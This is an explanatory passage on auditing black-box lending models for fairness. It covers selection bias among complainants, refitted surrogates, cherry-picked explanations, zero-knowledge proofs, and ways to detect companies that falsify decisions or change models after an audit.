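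Selection can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a different lender approves 250 of 500 people in each group. Half of the rejected people in group 1 complain because they have read that the lender discriminates against them, while only one in ten of the other applicants complains. The auditor receives 25 approvals and 25 rejections from group 0, and 25 approvals and 125 rejections from group 1. The measured gap is 0.33, although the true gap is zero. More complainants would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

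If the tendency to complain depends on the decision but not on the group, the auditor can still recover one measure of the disparity from the complainants, the ratio of the two groups' odds of approval (approvals divided by rejections). Among all applicants in the running example, the odds are 300/200 in group 0 and 200/300 in group 1, a ratio of 2.25. Among the complainants they are 15/100 and 10/150, which gives the same ratio. Epidemiologists rely on this property when they compare sick people with healthy people recruited separately. But the ratio among complainants is misleading for the second lender, where it is 5, compared with 1 among all applicants.

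FRAUD-Detect has an advantage here over the comparison of gaps. Each T or F rate covers only people in one group who received one decision, so it doesn't matter if some of these four categories complain more than others. The rates are biased only if the people who complain differ from the rest of their category, for example because people who narrowly missed approval complain most.

To avoid the bias altogether, the auditor could demand every decision from a certain period. But the company would supply the data, and a dishonest company could falsify them. Goyal and colleagues found that probes given only yes-or-no decisions were no better than chance at recognising false answers.

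Auditors may also lack reliable group labels. Complainants can state their own ethnicity, but a lender may never have recorded it for its other customers. An auditor who guesses it from names or addresses will put some people in the wrong group. If the groups are equal in size and the guess is wrong for 10% of each, regardless of the lender's decision, a gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.16. If one group is only 10% of the population, the same error rate means that half the people labelled as the minority belong to the majority, and the measured gap falls to about 0.10. The surrogate's gap shrinks in the same proportion, so the auditor will also underestimate how much of the gap the surrogate hides. When the black box uses addresses, guesses based on them may exaggerate the gap instead, because the mistakes are then related to the decisions. FRAUD-Detect has the same problem because it also sorts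 people by group.

### Refitting the surrogate

The auditor can answer the objection about innocent differences by measuring how large such differences usually are. Fitting a surrogate to the suing set requires only the complainants' data and the decisions they received, and the auditor has both. The auditor can therefore fit a surrogate for fidelity alone, using the same kind of model as the company's surrogate, with the same size limit and permitted attributes. Its parity gap and group divergence provide a baseline for the company's surrogate.

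Suppose the refitted surrogate in the running example matches the honest one. The auditor can then attribute 0.048 of the 0.20 that the lender's fairwashed surrogate hides to the limits of a simple surrogate, but the other 0.152 needs an explanation. In the example with income and home ownership, the refit produces the honest rule, so the auditor can ask the lender why it gave up a point of fidelity to use the income rule.

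A single refit may be misleading, because many fitting programs make random choices and give a different surrogate each time. The auditor can run the program 99 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. If the company ran the same program once on the same data, its surrogate is one more random draw and would have the smallest gap of all 100 only 1% of the time. The auditor therefore knows the rate of false alarms, which no fixed threshold on the divergence provides. If the program always finds the best surrogate, as CORELS does for rule lists, a single refit is enough. A submitted rule list with a higher total of errors and length than the refit's cannot have come from an honest run of CORELS with the declared settings.

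The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the auditor knows what the company did. The company may have fitted its surrogate to 20,000 customers instead of the 1,000 who complained, or grouped ages or incomes differently, so an honest surrogate could differ from the auditor's. A company accused on the basis of a refit could also search for settings that make its surrogate look ordinary and claim to have used them. If honest refits have gaps between 0.10 and 0.20, a dishonest company can submit a surrogate with a gap of 0.10 without standing out.

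The auditor can also use the refitted surrogate in place of the company's, since it explains the same decisions and nobody chose it to look fair. The auditor can then get an honest explanation without proving bad faith. Even this surrogate may understate the gap, so the auditor should report the measured gap with it. The company may still have a legal duty to explain its decisions, and it knows things the auditor does not, including which attributes the black box used.

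### Choosing one explanation from many

A company can mislead an auditor without changing the fitting procedure, by running it many times and keeping the result it likes best. Hinns and colleagues study this kind of selection in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They call a counterfactual explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available by the company's own criterion.

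In one example, a lender rejects a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved a man of the same age with the same type of job and an income of €28,000, or a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest facts, it should report the first, which changes two and reveals that gender matters. It can instead report the second, which changes three, and claim afterwards that it prefers the smallest overall distance between the applicant and the approved person, a measure on which the second explanation is better.

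The researchers consider three levels of access for the auditor:

- With full procedural access, the company states everything, including its code, data, model, criterion and random seeds.
- With partial procedural access, something is missing, such as the seeds or the model.
- With explanation-only access, the auditor sees nothing but the explanations.

An auditor with full access can sometimes detect that a company has been selective about which explanations it gives. In one simulation, a company explained a random forest on Adult Income with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, and avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the company claimed to minimise distance, an auditor who reran the procedure found better explanations that the company had passed over. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, detection depended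 on how many people the auditor checked. The auditor found no discrepancies among the first ten people and eight among the first 100.

With partial access, the auditor has to judge whether the explanations look unusual, and often they don't. The researchers ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, once with all attributes open to change and once with the sensitive ones excluded. They averaged each run's results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one, so an auditor who expected selected explanations to be worse would have misidentified the restricted run. With explanations alone, detection is practically impossible unless something limits what the company could have done. For instance, if a company claims to use a linear model, an auditor might notice explanations that are too complicated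 for one.

Even if an auditor with full access reruns the declared procedure and gets exactly the same explanation, this proves only that the procedure could have produced it. Hinns and colleagues stress that a rerun can't show whether the company tried other procedures first without reporting them. They therefore recommend that regulators or industries agree on standard methods and criteria beforehand, and that companies use seeds announced in advance or average over several seeds.

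Surrogates are easier to check than counterfactual explanations in that a surrogate fitted to the suing set depends only on decisions the auditor already has, whereas searching for counterfactuals requires the model's decisions about people who don't exist. But a company can select surrogates in the same way. Suppose the gaps of honest fits in the running example follow a bell curve across seeds, with a mean of 0.152 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The smallest gap would then be about 0.11 in 10 runs and about 0.08 in 100 runs. If a company kept the best of 100 runs, the auditor's 99 refits would expose it only about half the time, since the smallest of all 199 gaps is about equally likely to be the company's or the auditor's.

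If a regulator fixes the program, settings, data and seed before anyone fits a surrogate, the company loses this freedom. The auditor runs the program once and checks that the result is identical to the company's surrogate. Only one honest result is possible, so the company can't explain a difference as normal variation. The regulator should draw the seed after the company has handed over its decisions and attributes. A company that knew the seed earlier could try different ways of preparing the data until the fixed procedure produced a surrogate it liked.

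### Cryptographic proofs of an explanation

An auditor can't rerun a procedure that depends on a secret model, but a zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince the auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME, whose local explanations are small linear models.

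The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't later claim it was computed from different ones. The company can also commit to LIME's settings or make them public. When a customer asks for an explanation, the company returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

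The proof covers each step of LIME. LIME generates random artificial people similar to the customer, and the company could steer the result if it were free to choose them. The company therefore commits to one random number in advance, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the artificial people. The proof then shows that the model's decisions about them are genuine. For the linear model, the company proves only that the finished model is close to the best possible one, which takes much less work than proving every step of the fitting.

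Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, including Adult Income. For neural networks explained with standard versions of LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and took up 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest point where the decision changes took 4.85 minutes. These times are for a 64-processor server and very small networks, with two layers of 16 units each. At 1.5 minutes per person, proofs for 1,000 complainants would take one such server about 25 hours to generate and two minutes to check. Generating them for a realistic credit model could take far longer.

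A valid proof shows that the company followed the declared method with the committed model, but not that the method gives a faithful explanation or that the company chose its settings for good reasons before committing to them. Yadav and colleagues say that ExpProof can't stop a company from training a model to discriminate while producing innocent explanations. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the company trained the model. If the company commits to a model only after people complain, the proof doesn't establish that this model made the earlier decisions.

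ExpProof covers local explanations, so a global surrogate would need a different proof. When the company fits the surrogate to the suing set alone, a proof is unnecessary because the auditor can refit it. If the company fitted the surrogate to other customers' confidential data, it could use a proof to show that the surrogate has the highest possible fidelity on those data without disclosing them. This seems feasible for a logistic regression, where a short calculation can confirm that a solution is close to the best. For a rule list, the company would have to prove that none of an enormous number of candidate lists is better, which would probably take much more computation.

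Other systems prove facts about the black box's fairness directly, without using an explanation. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) has customers make their own commitments so that the company can't alter their recorded queries before the audit. *FairZK* (2025) proves limits on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the people it judges. The proof takes less computation because it doesn't use a particular dataset. Such proofs are more useful than a proof about a surrogate to an auditor who mainly wants to know whether a lender discriminates.

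According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), however, many proofs of this kind establish a property only on a given test dataset. If the people in that dataset differ from the lender's applicants, a correct proof can give the wrong impression of the lender's decisions, just as a correct calculation on an unusual group of complainants can.

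## A company that falsifies the decisions it shows the auditor

Every fidelity test needs a true record of the black box's decisions. If the company supplies that record, it can show the auditor different decisions from the ones it gives its customers, then submit a surrogate that matches the falsified record perfectly.

Suppose the auditor in the running example has only a list of the 1,000 applicants to ask about, and no complainants. The lender runs its fairwashed surrogate on the list and reports the results as the black box's decisions, which falsifies 120 of those decisions.

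| Measurement | With the real decisions | With the false decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Black box's parity gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gap that the surrogate hides | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fidelity, overall and in each group | 88% | 100% |
| Group divergence | 0.34 | 0 |
| Parity gap of a surrogate that the auditor refits | 0.152 | 0 |

A held-out set doesn't help if the lender also supplies the decisions for the people in it. A fidelity of 100% might look suspicious, since simple surrogates rarely reach it, but the lender can add a few random disagreements in both groups.

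*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* proves that an auditor whose only source is the company cannot detect falsified answers that meet the fairness requirement, because a fair company could have given the same answers. Researchers often call this kind of falsification fairwashing too, even when the company offers no surrogate.

Falsifying decisions is riskier for a company than choosing a flattering surrogate. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that fabricated outputs may bring severe penalties, whereas a company can describe a convenient choice of model in vague terms such as "model search". A lender also can't defend a false record as an honest simplification, as it can a poor surrogate.

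Companies have nevertheless misled regulators about their services. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the results before the regulators could find them. This cost less than checking all advertisements systematically.

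### Decisions that complainants already hold

FRAUD-Detect avoids this problem because complainants bring the decisions they received. The lender can't change a letter it has already sent, so the auditor gets the figures in the middle column of the table whatever the lender now claims.

This protects only the complainants' own decisions. Complainants are not a random sample, so the auditor may need the lender's full record to correct for that, and the lender can falsify everyone else's entries.

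The auditor can use the complainants' letters to check that record. Hiding the whole gap in the running example takes at least 100 false entries, just as a surrogate needs at least 100 disagreements to hide it. According to the 2026 paper on oblivious audits, if $m$ of $n$ entries are false and the auditor has $k$ letters, the chance that at least one letter contradicts the record is

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k,$$

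where $q$ is the chance that the company doesn't recognise a person as someone whose decision the auditor already knows. With 100 false entries out of 1,000 and $q = 1$, ten letters expose the lender 65% of the time and 30 letters 96% of the time.

If the lender knows who complained, it can report their decisions truthfully and falsify the others, so $q$ is zero. The auditor should therefore obtain the record before naming the complainants. This works only if the auditor doesn't leak their names. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier work on manipulated audits assumes the auditor can be trusted. It studies a company that works with a dishonest auditor.

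The formula also assumes that false entries are as common among people with letters as among everyone else, but complainants are mostly people the lender rejected. The lender can close its gap by recording 100 of group 0's 300 approvals as rejections and leaving all other entries unchanged. The letters of all 500 rejected applicants would then match the record. Letters from approved applicants in group 0 are far more useful, since each has a one-in-three chance of contradicting the record. Five of them would expose the lender about 87% of the time.

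A company may refuse to hand over everyone's decisions because they are confidential. The 2026 paper proposes a protocol in which the company instead records and commits to its decisions about a large agreed set of people. The auditor then reads a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Since the company doesn't know whom the auditor will check, it has to make the whole set look fair, with some margin for chance.

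The researchers calculated how often an auditor would catch a company that hid half its gap. Their protocol often roughly doubled the detection rate. On a text dataset where the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of people, the rate stayed very low even with 50 independently known decisions. These calculations may overstate the benefit because the researchers assumed that the company falsifies enough answers to satisfy a cautious formula for passing the audit, and it might pass with fewer.

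### Comparing two sources of decisions

The letters are an example of a second source that the company can't alter. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* develops a general test that compares a company's answers to the auditor with the decisions that ordinary users see. If the auditor can match each answer exactly to the corresponding decision, a single contradiction is enough to expose the company.

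The inputs often don't match exactly. For example, a recruitment tool may let an auditor specify an applicant's gender, while its public website accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from the last letter of the first name, which the researchers found to be right 94.2% of the time for French names. A wrong guess can make an honest company appear to contradict itself. The auditor therefore counts contradictions and raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a threshold that an honest company would stay within 95% of the time. With 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about 7 contradictions on average, and the threshold is about 12.

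The researchers simulated this on the Adult Income dataset. The public model approved women at 24% of the rate for men, and the company changed some of the women's rejections to approvals in its answers to the auditor. Changing about 32% of those rejections raised the ratio in its answers to the required minimum of 80%. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the two-source test detected this manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons raised the detection rate to 100%, but left the auditor with a much less precise estimate of fairness.

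The 70% is lower than the paper's formula implies. If 32% of all the answers compared were false, the auditor should expect about 43 contradictions and would almost always raise an alarm. The difference is probably because the company changed only women's rejections, which made the false share of all its answers much lower than 32%. An auditor who uses the formula to plan a test should therefore enter the share of all answers that are false.

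The auditor must also estimate the normal rate of contradictions without the company's help. If the lender could persuade the auditor that 15% of entries usually differ because of clerical errors, it could falsify 10% of them undetected. But the normal rate can be high even when a company is honest. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, found that the systems showed consumers different sources than they returned through their developer interfaces. The auditor therefore can't treat a mismatch as proof of falsification without knowing the normal rate.

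The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor at the public interface. An auditor can disguise visits to a website, but posing as hundreds of loan applicants is harder when the lender checks identities, so collecting letters from real applicants is more practical.

Without a second source, an auditor could look for signs of falsification inside the model. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect when a developer had reported a model's response to a different input instead of its real one. Access to the model's internal calculations helped more than extra queries or larger probes, and the earliest layers helped most. But the auditor would have to get those calculations from the company under suspicion and be sure they were genuine.

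### Prior knowledge about the correct decisions

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, propose that the auditor collect a dataset of people whose true outcomes it already knows and ask the company for its decisions about them. A competent model should get most of these decisions right, so if the company's answers contain more errors than a set threshold, the auditor suspects that the company falsified some of them to look fair.

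Suppose the auditor knows which of the 1,000 applicants would repay a loan. The lender's real decisions are wrong for 15% of them, and the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 20%. Hiding the whole gap requires 100 false answers. If the real decisions about those 100 people were all correct, falsifying them raises the error rate to 25%, and the lender fails the check. In that case, it can falsify only 50 of them, which hides half the gap.

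However, the lender can choose to falsify its decisions about applicants its model is unsure about. If half of the real decisions about these applicants were wrong, changing them corrects as many errors as it creates, so the error rate stays at 15% and the lender can hide the whole gap. The labelled dataset therefore limits how much the lender can hide only when there are few such applicants and the threshold is close to the real model's error rate.

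The dataset must also stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, if any exist. If the lender had the labels, it could start by changing decisions that were wrong anyway, which would make its answers both fairer and more accurate. The researchers see the same weakness in FRAUD-Detect because the company already has everything the auditor uses.

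They also derive a formula for the chance of catching a company that changes as few answers as possible. It represents the $n$ answers as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The plausible answers form a ball of radius $\tau$ around the true labels, and the perfectly fair answers form a flat surface at distance $\delta$ from the ball's centre. The company moves from its real answers to the nearest point on the surface, and the auditor catches it if that point is outside the ball. If the company's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the chance of detection is

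$$\frac{1}{W_n}\left(\int_{\varphi}^{\pi/2} \sin^n\theta\,d\theta - \cos\varphi\,\sin^{n-1}\varphi\right), \qquad \cos\varphi = \frac{\delta}{\tau}, \qquad W_n = \int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta.$$

The published formula, rewritten in this form, has a plus instead of the minus inside the brackets. This must be a mistake, because with two answers and $\delta = \tau/2$ it gives a probability of 1.16, while the geometry gives 0.06.

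When $\delta$ is zero, the auditor never catches the company. This happens if the true outcomes are equally favourable in both groups, because making unfair answers fairer then also brings them closer to the truth. For larger $\delta$, the formula probably overstates the auditor's chance of catching the company. Nearly all the volume of a ball with hundreds of dimensions is close to its surface, so the formula implicitly assumes that the company's real answers only just pass the accuracy check. Even small changes would make such answers fail, whereas a company with a more accurate model could falsify its answers more and still pass.

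The researchers used two datasets to test how much unfairness a company could hide. With census records from Minnesota, they predicted who had a job and compared white people with everyone else. With photographs of celebrities, they predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling and compared men with women. They falsified the answers using four standard methods for making models fairer. In these experiments, the company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all of the original unfairness.

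The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task and increased the audit from 100 people to 5,000. The amount a company could hide without exceeding the threshold fell to zero for smiling, the easiest task. It stayed above zero in the other three cases they plotted, which were another attribute of the photographs and two kinds of employment model. The threshold was strict enough that an honest company whose model was slightly worse than the best would probably exceed it. The theory avoids such false alarms by assuming that every honest company's answers count as plausible.

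For a lender, the labels would be hard to obtain, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The method is better suited to tasks such as content moderation, where an auditor can judge independently whether a platform should have removed a post.

### Changing the model after an honest audit

A company can also answer every question truthfully and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, introduced manipulation-proof auditing to deal with this. They assume that the company can't change its answers about the people in the audit, since the auditor could ask about them again, but that it may change its decisions about anyone else. An audit is manipulation-proof if the estimated gap $\hat\Delta$ stays accurate whatever the company does within these limits:

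$$\max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}(h,S)} |\Delta_{h'} - \hat\Delta| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $S$ is the set of people in the audit, $\mathcal{H}(h,S)$ contains every model of the declared kind that makes the same decisions for them as the audited model $h$, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

Random sampling can give an accurate estimate without meeting this condition. In Yan and Zhang's example, the company rejects everyone in one group, and the auditor asks about a random half of the other group. The auditor can estimate the gap well, but the company can then change its decisions about the people the auditor didn't ask about and shift the gap by up to 0.5.

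If the auditor knows that the company uses a simple kind of model, a few well-chosen questions can prevent this. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income and nobody below it. Among 1,000 applicants ranked by income, the auditor can find the cut-off with ten questions by halving the range each time. The lender then can't change any of the 1,000 decisions without contradicting an answer or abandoning its declared rule. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible general strategy for choosing questions, but it takes too much computation to use, so they also provide a practical approximation.

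Such strategies lose their advantage when the model is very flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the company's models can produce any pattern of decisions, no strategy gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the same number of people from each group. The answers about some people then reveal nothing about the others. After the audit, the distance between the smallest and largest possible gaps is

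$$2 - (\text{audited share of group 0} + \text{audited share of group 1}).$$

If the auditor asks about 50 people from each group in the running example, the distance is $2 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 1.8$. With a typical sample, the gap could be anywhere between −0.88 and 0.92. To reduce the distance to 0.2, the auditor would have to ask about 90% of each group.

The researchers also measured this distance for real types of model after a random audit of 10% of the people in a dataset. They tried 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees. On Adult Income, the distance was very small for linear models but near the maximum of 2 for the most flexible trees. The most accurate configurations usually left little room for manipulation, so a company that only wants accuracy would probably be easy to audit. But a dishonest company could choose the most manipulable configuration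 and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap can grow after an audit. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, which means those it rejected in the favoured group and those it approved in the other group. If the auditor checks $B$ people and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, the company can increase the gap by at least

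$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

whenever $N$ is larger than $B$. In the running example, the lender rejected 200 people in group 0 and approved 200 in group 1, so $N$ is 400, and $s_{\max}$ is 500. Checking 100 people leaves room for an increase of $(400-100)/500 = 0.6$, which would take the gap from 0.20 to 0.80.

Even this assumes the best case, in which all 100 people checked are among the 400 whose decisions the lender could use to widen the gap. A random sample of 100 would include only about 40 of them, so the lender could still widen the gap by up to 0.72.

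The ideal sample is also useless for measuring the current gap, because it contains only rejected people from group 0 and approved people from group 1. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider samples whose gap must be close to the real one. For 50 people from each group and a tolerance of 0.05, their formula gives a possible increase of at least 0.675. But the formula compares only the sizes of the two gaps, so the sample may show group 1 as the favoured group. If the sample must also favour the same group as the real gap, the minimum is 0.715, almost the same as for a random sample.

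These figures apply to a company that can use a model of unlimited flexibility and doesn't mind how many bad decisions it makes. To widen the gap by 0.6, the lender would have to approve unaudited people in group 0 and reject unaudited people in group 1 regardless of whether they would repay. Verma and colleagues also searched for the most biased logistic regression or neural network that matched the audited answers, using data on school students, German credit applicants and COMPAS. The increases in the gap were much smaller than the theoretical minimum for a company with an unlimited model. For logistic regressions on COMPAS, they were very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people.

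The same danger applies to a surrogate, which may describe the audited black box faithfully only until the lender replaces that black box. An auditor can reduce the risk by repeating the audit and collecting letters from new applicants, since each letter records another decision that the lender can't later deny.
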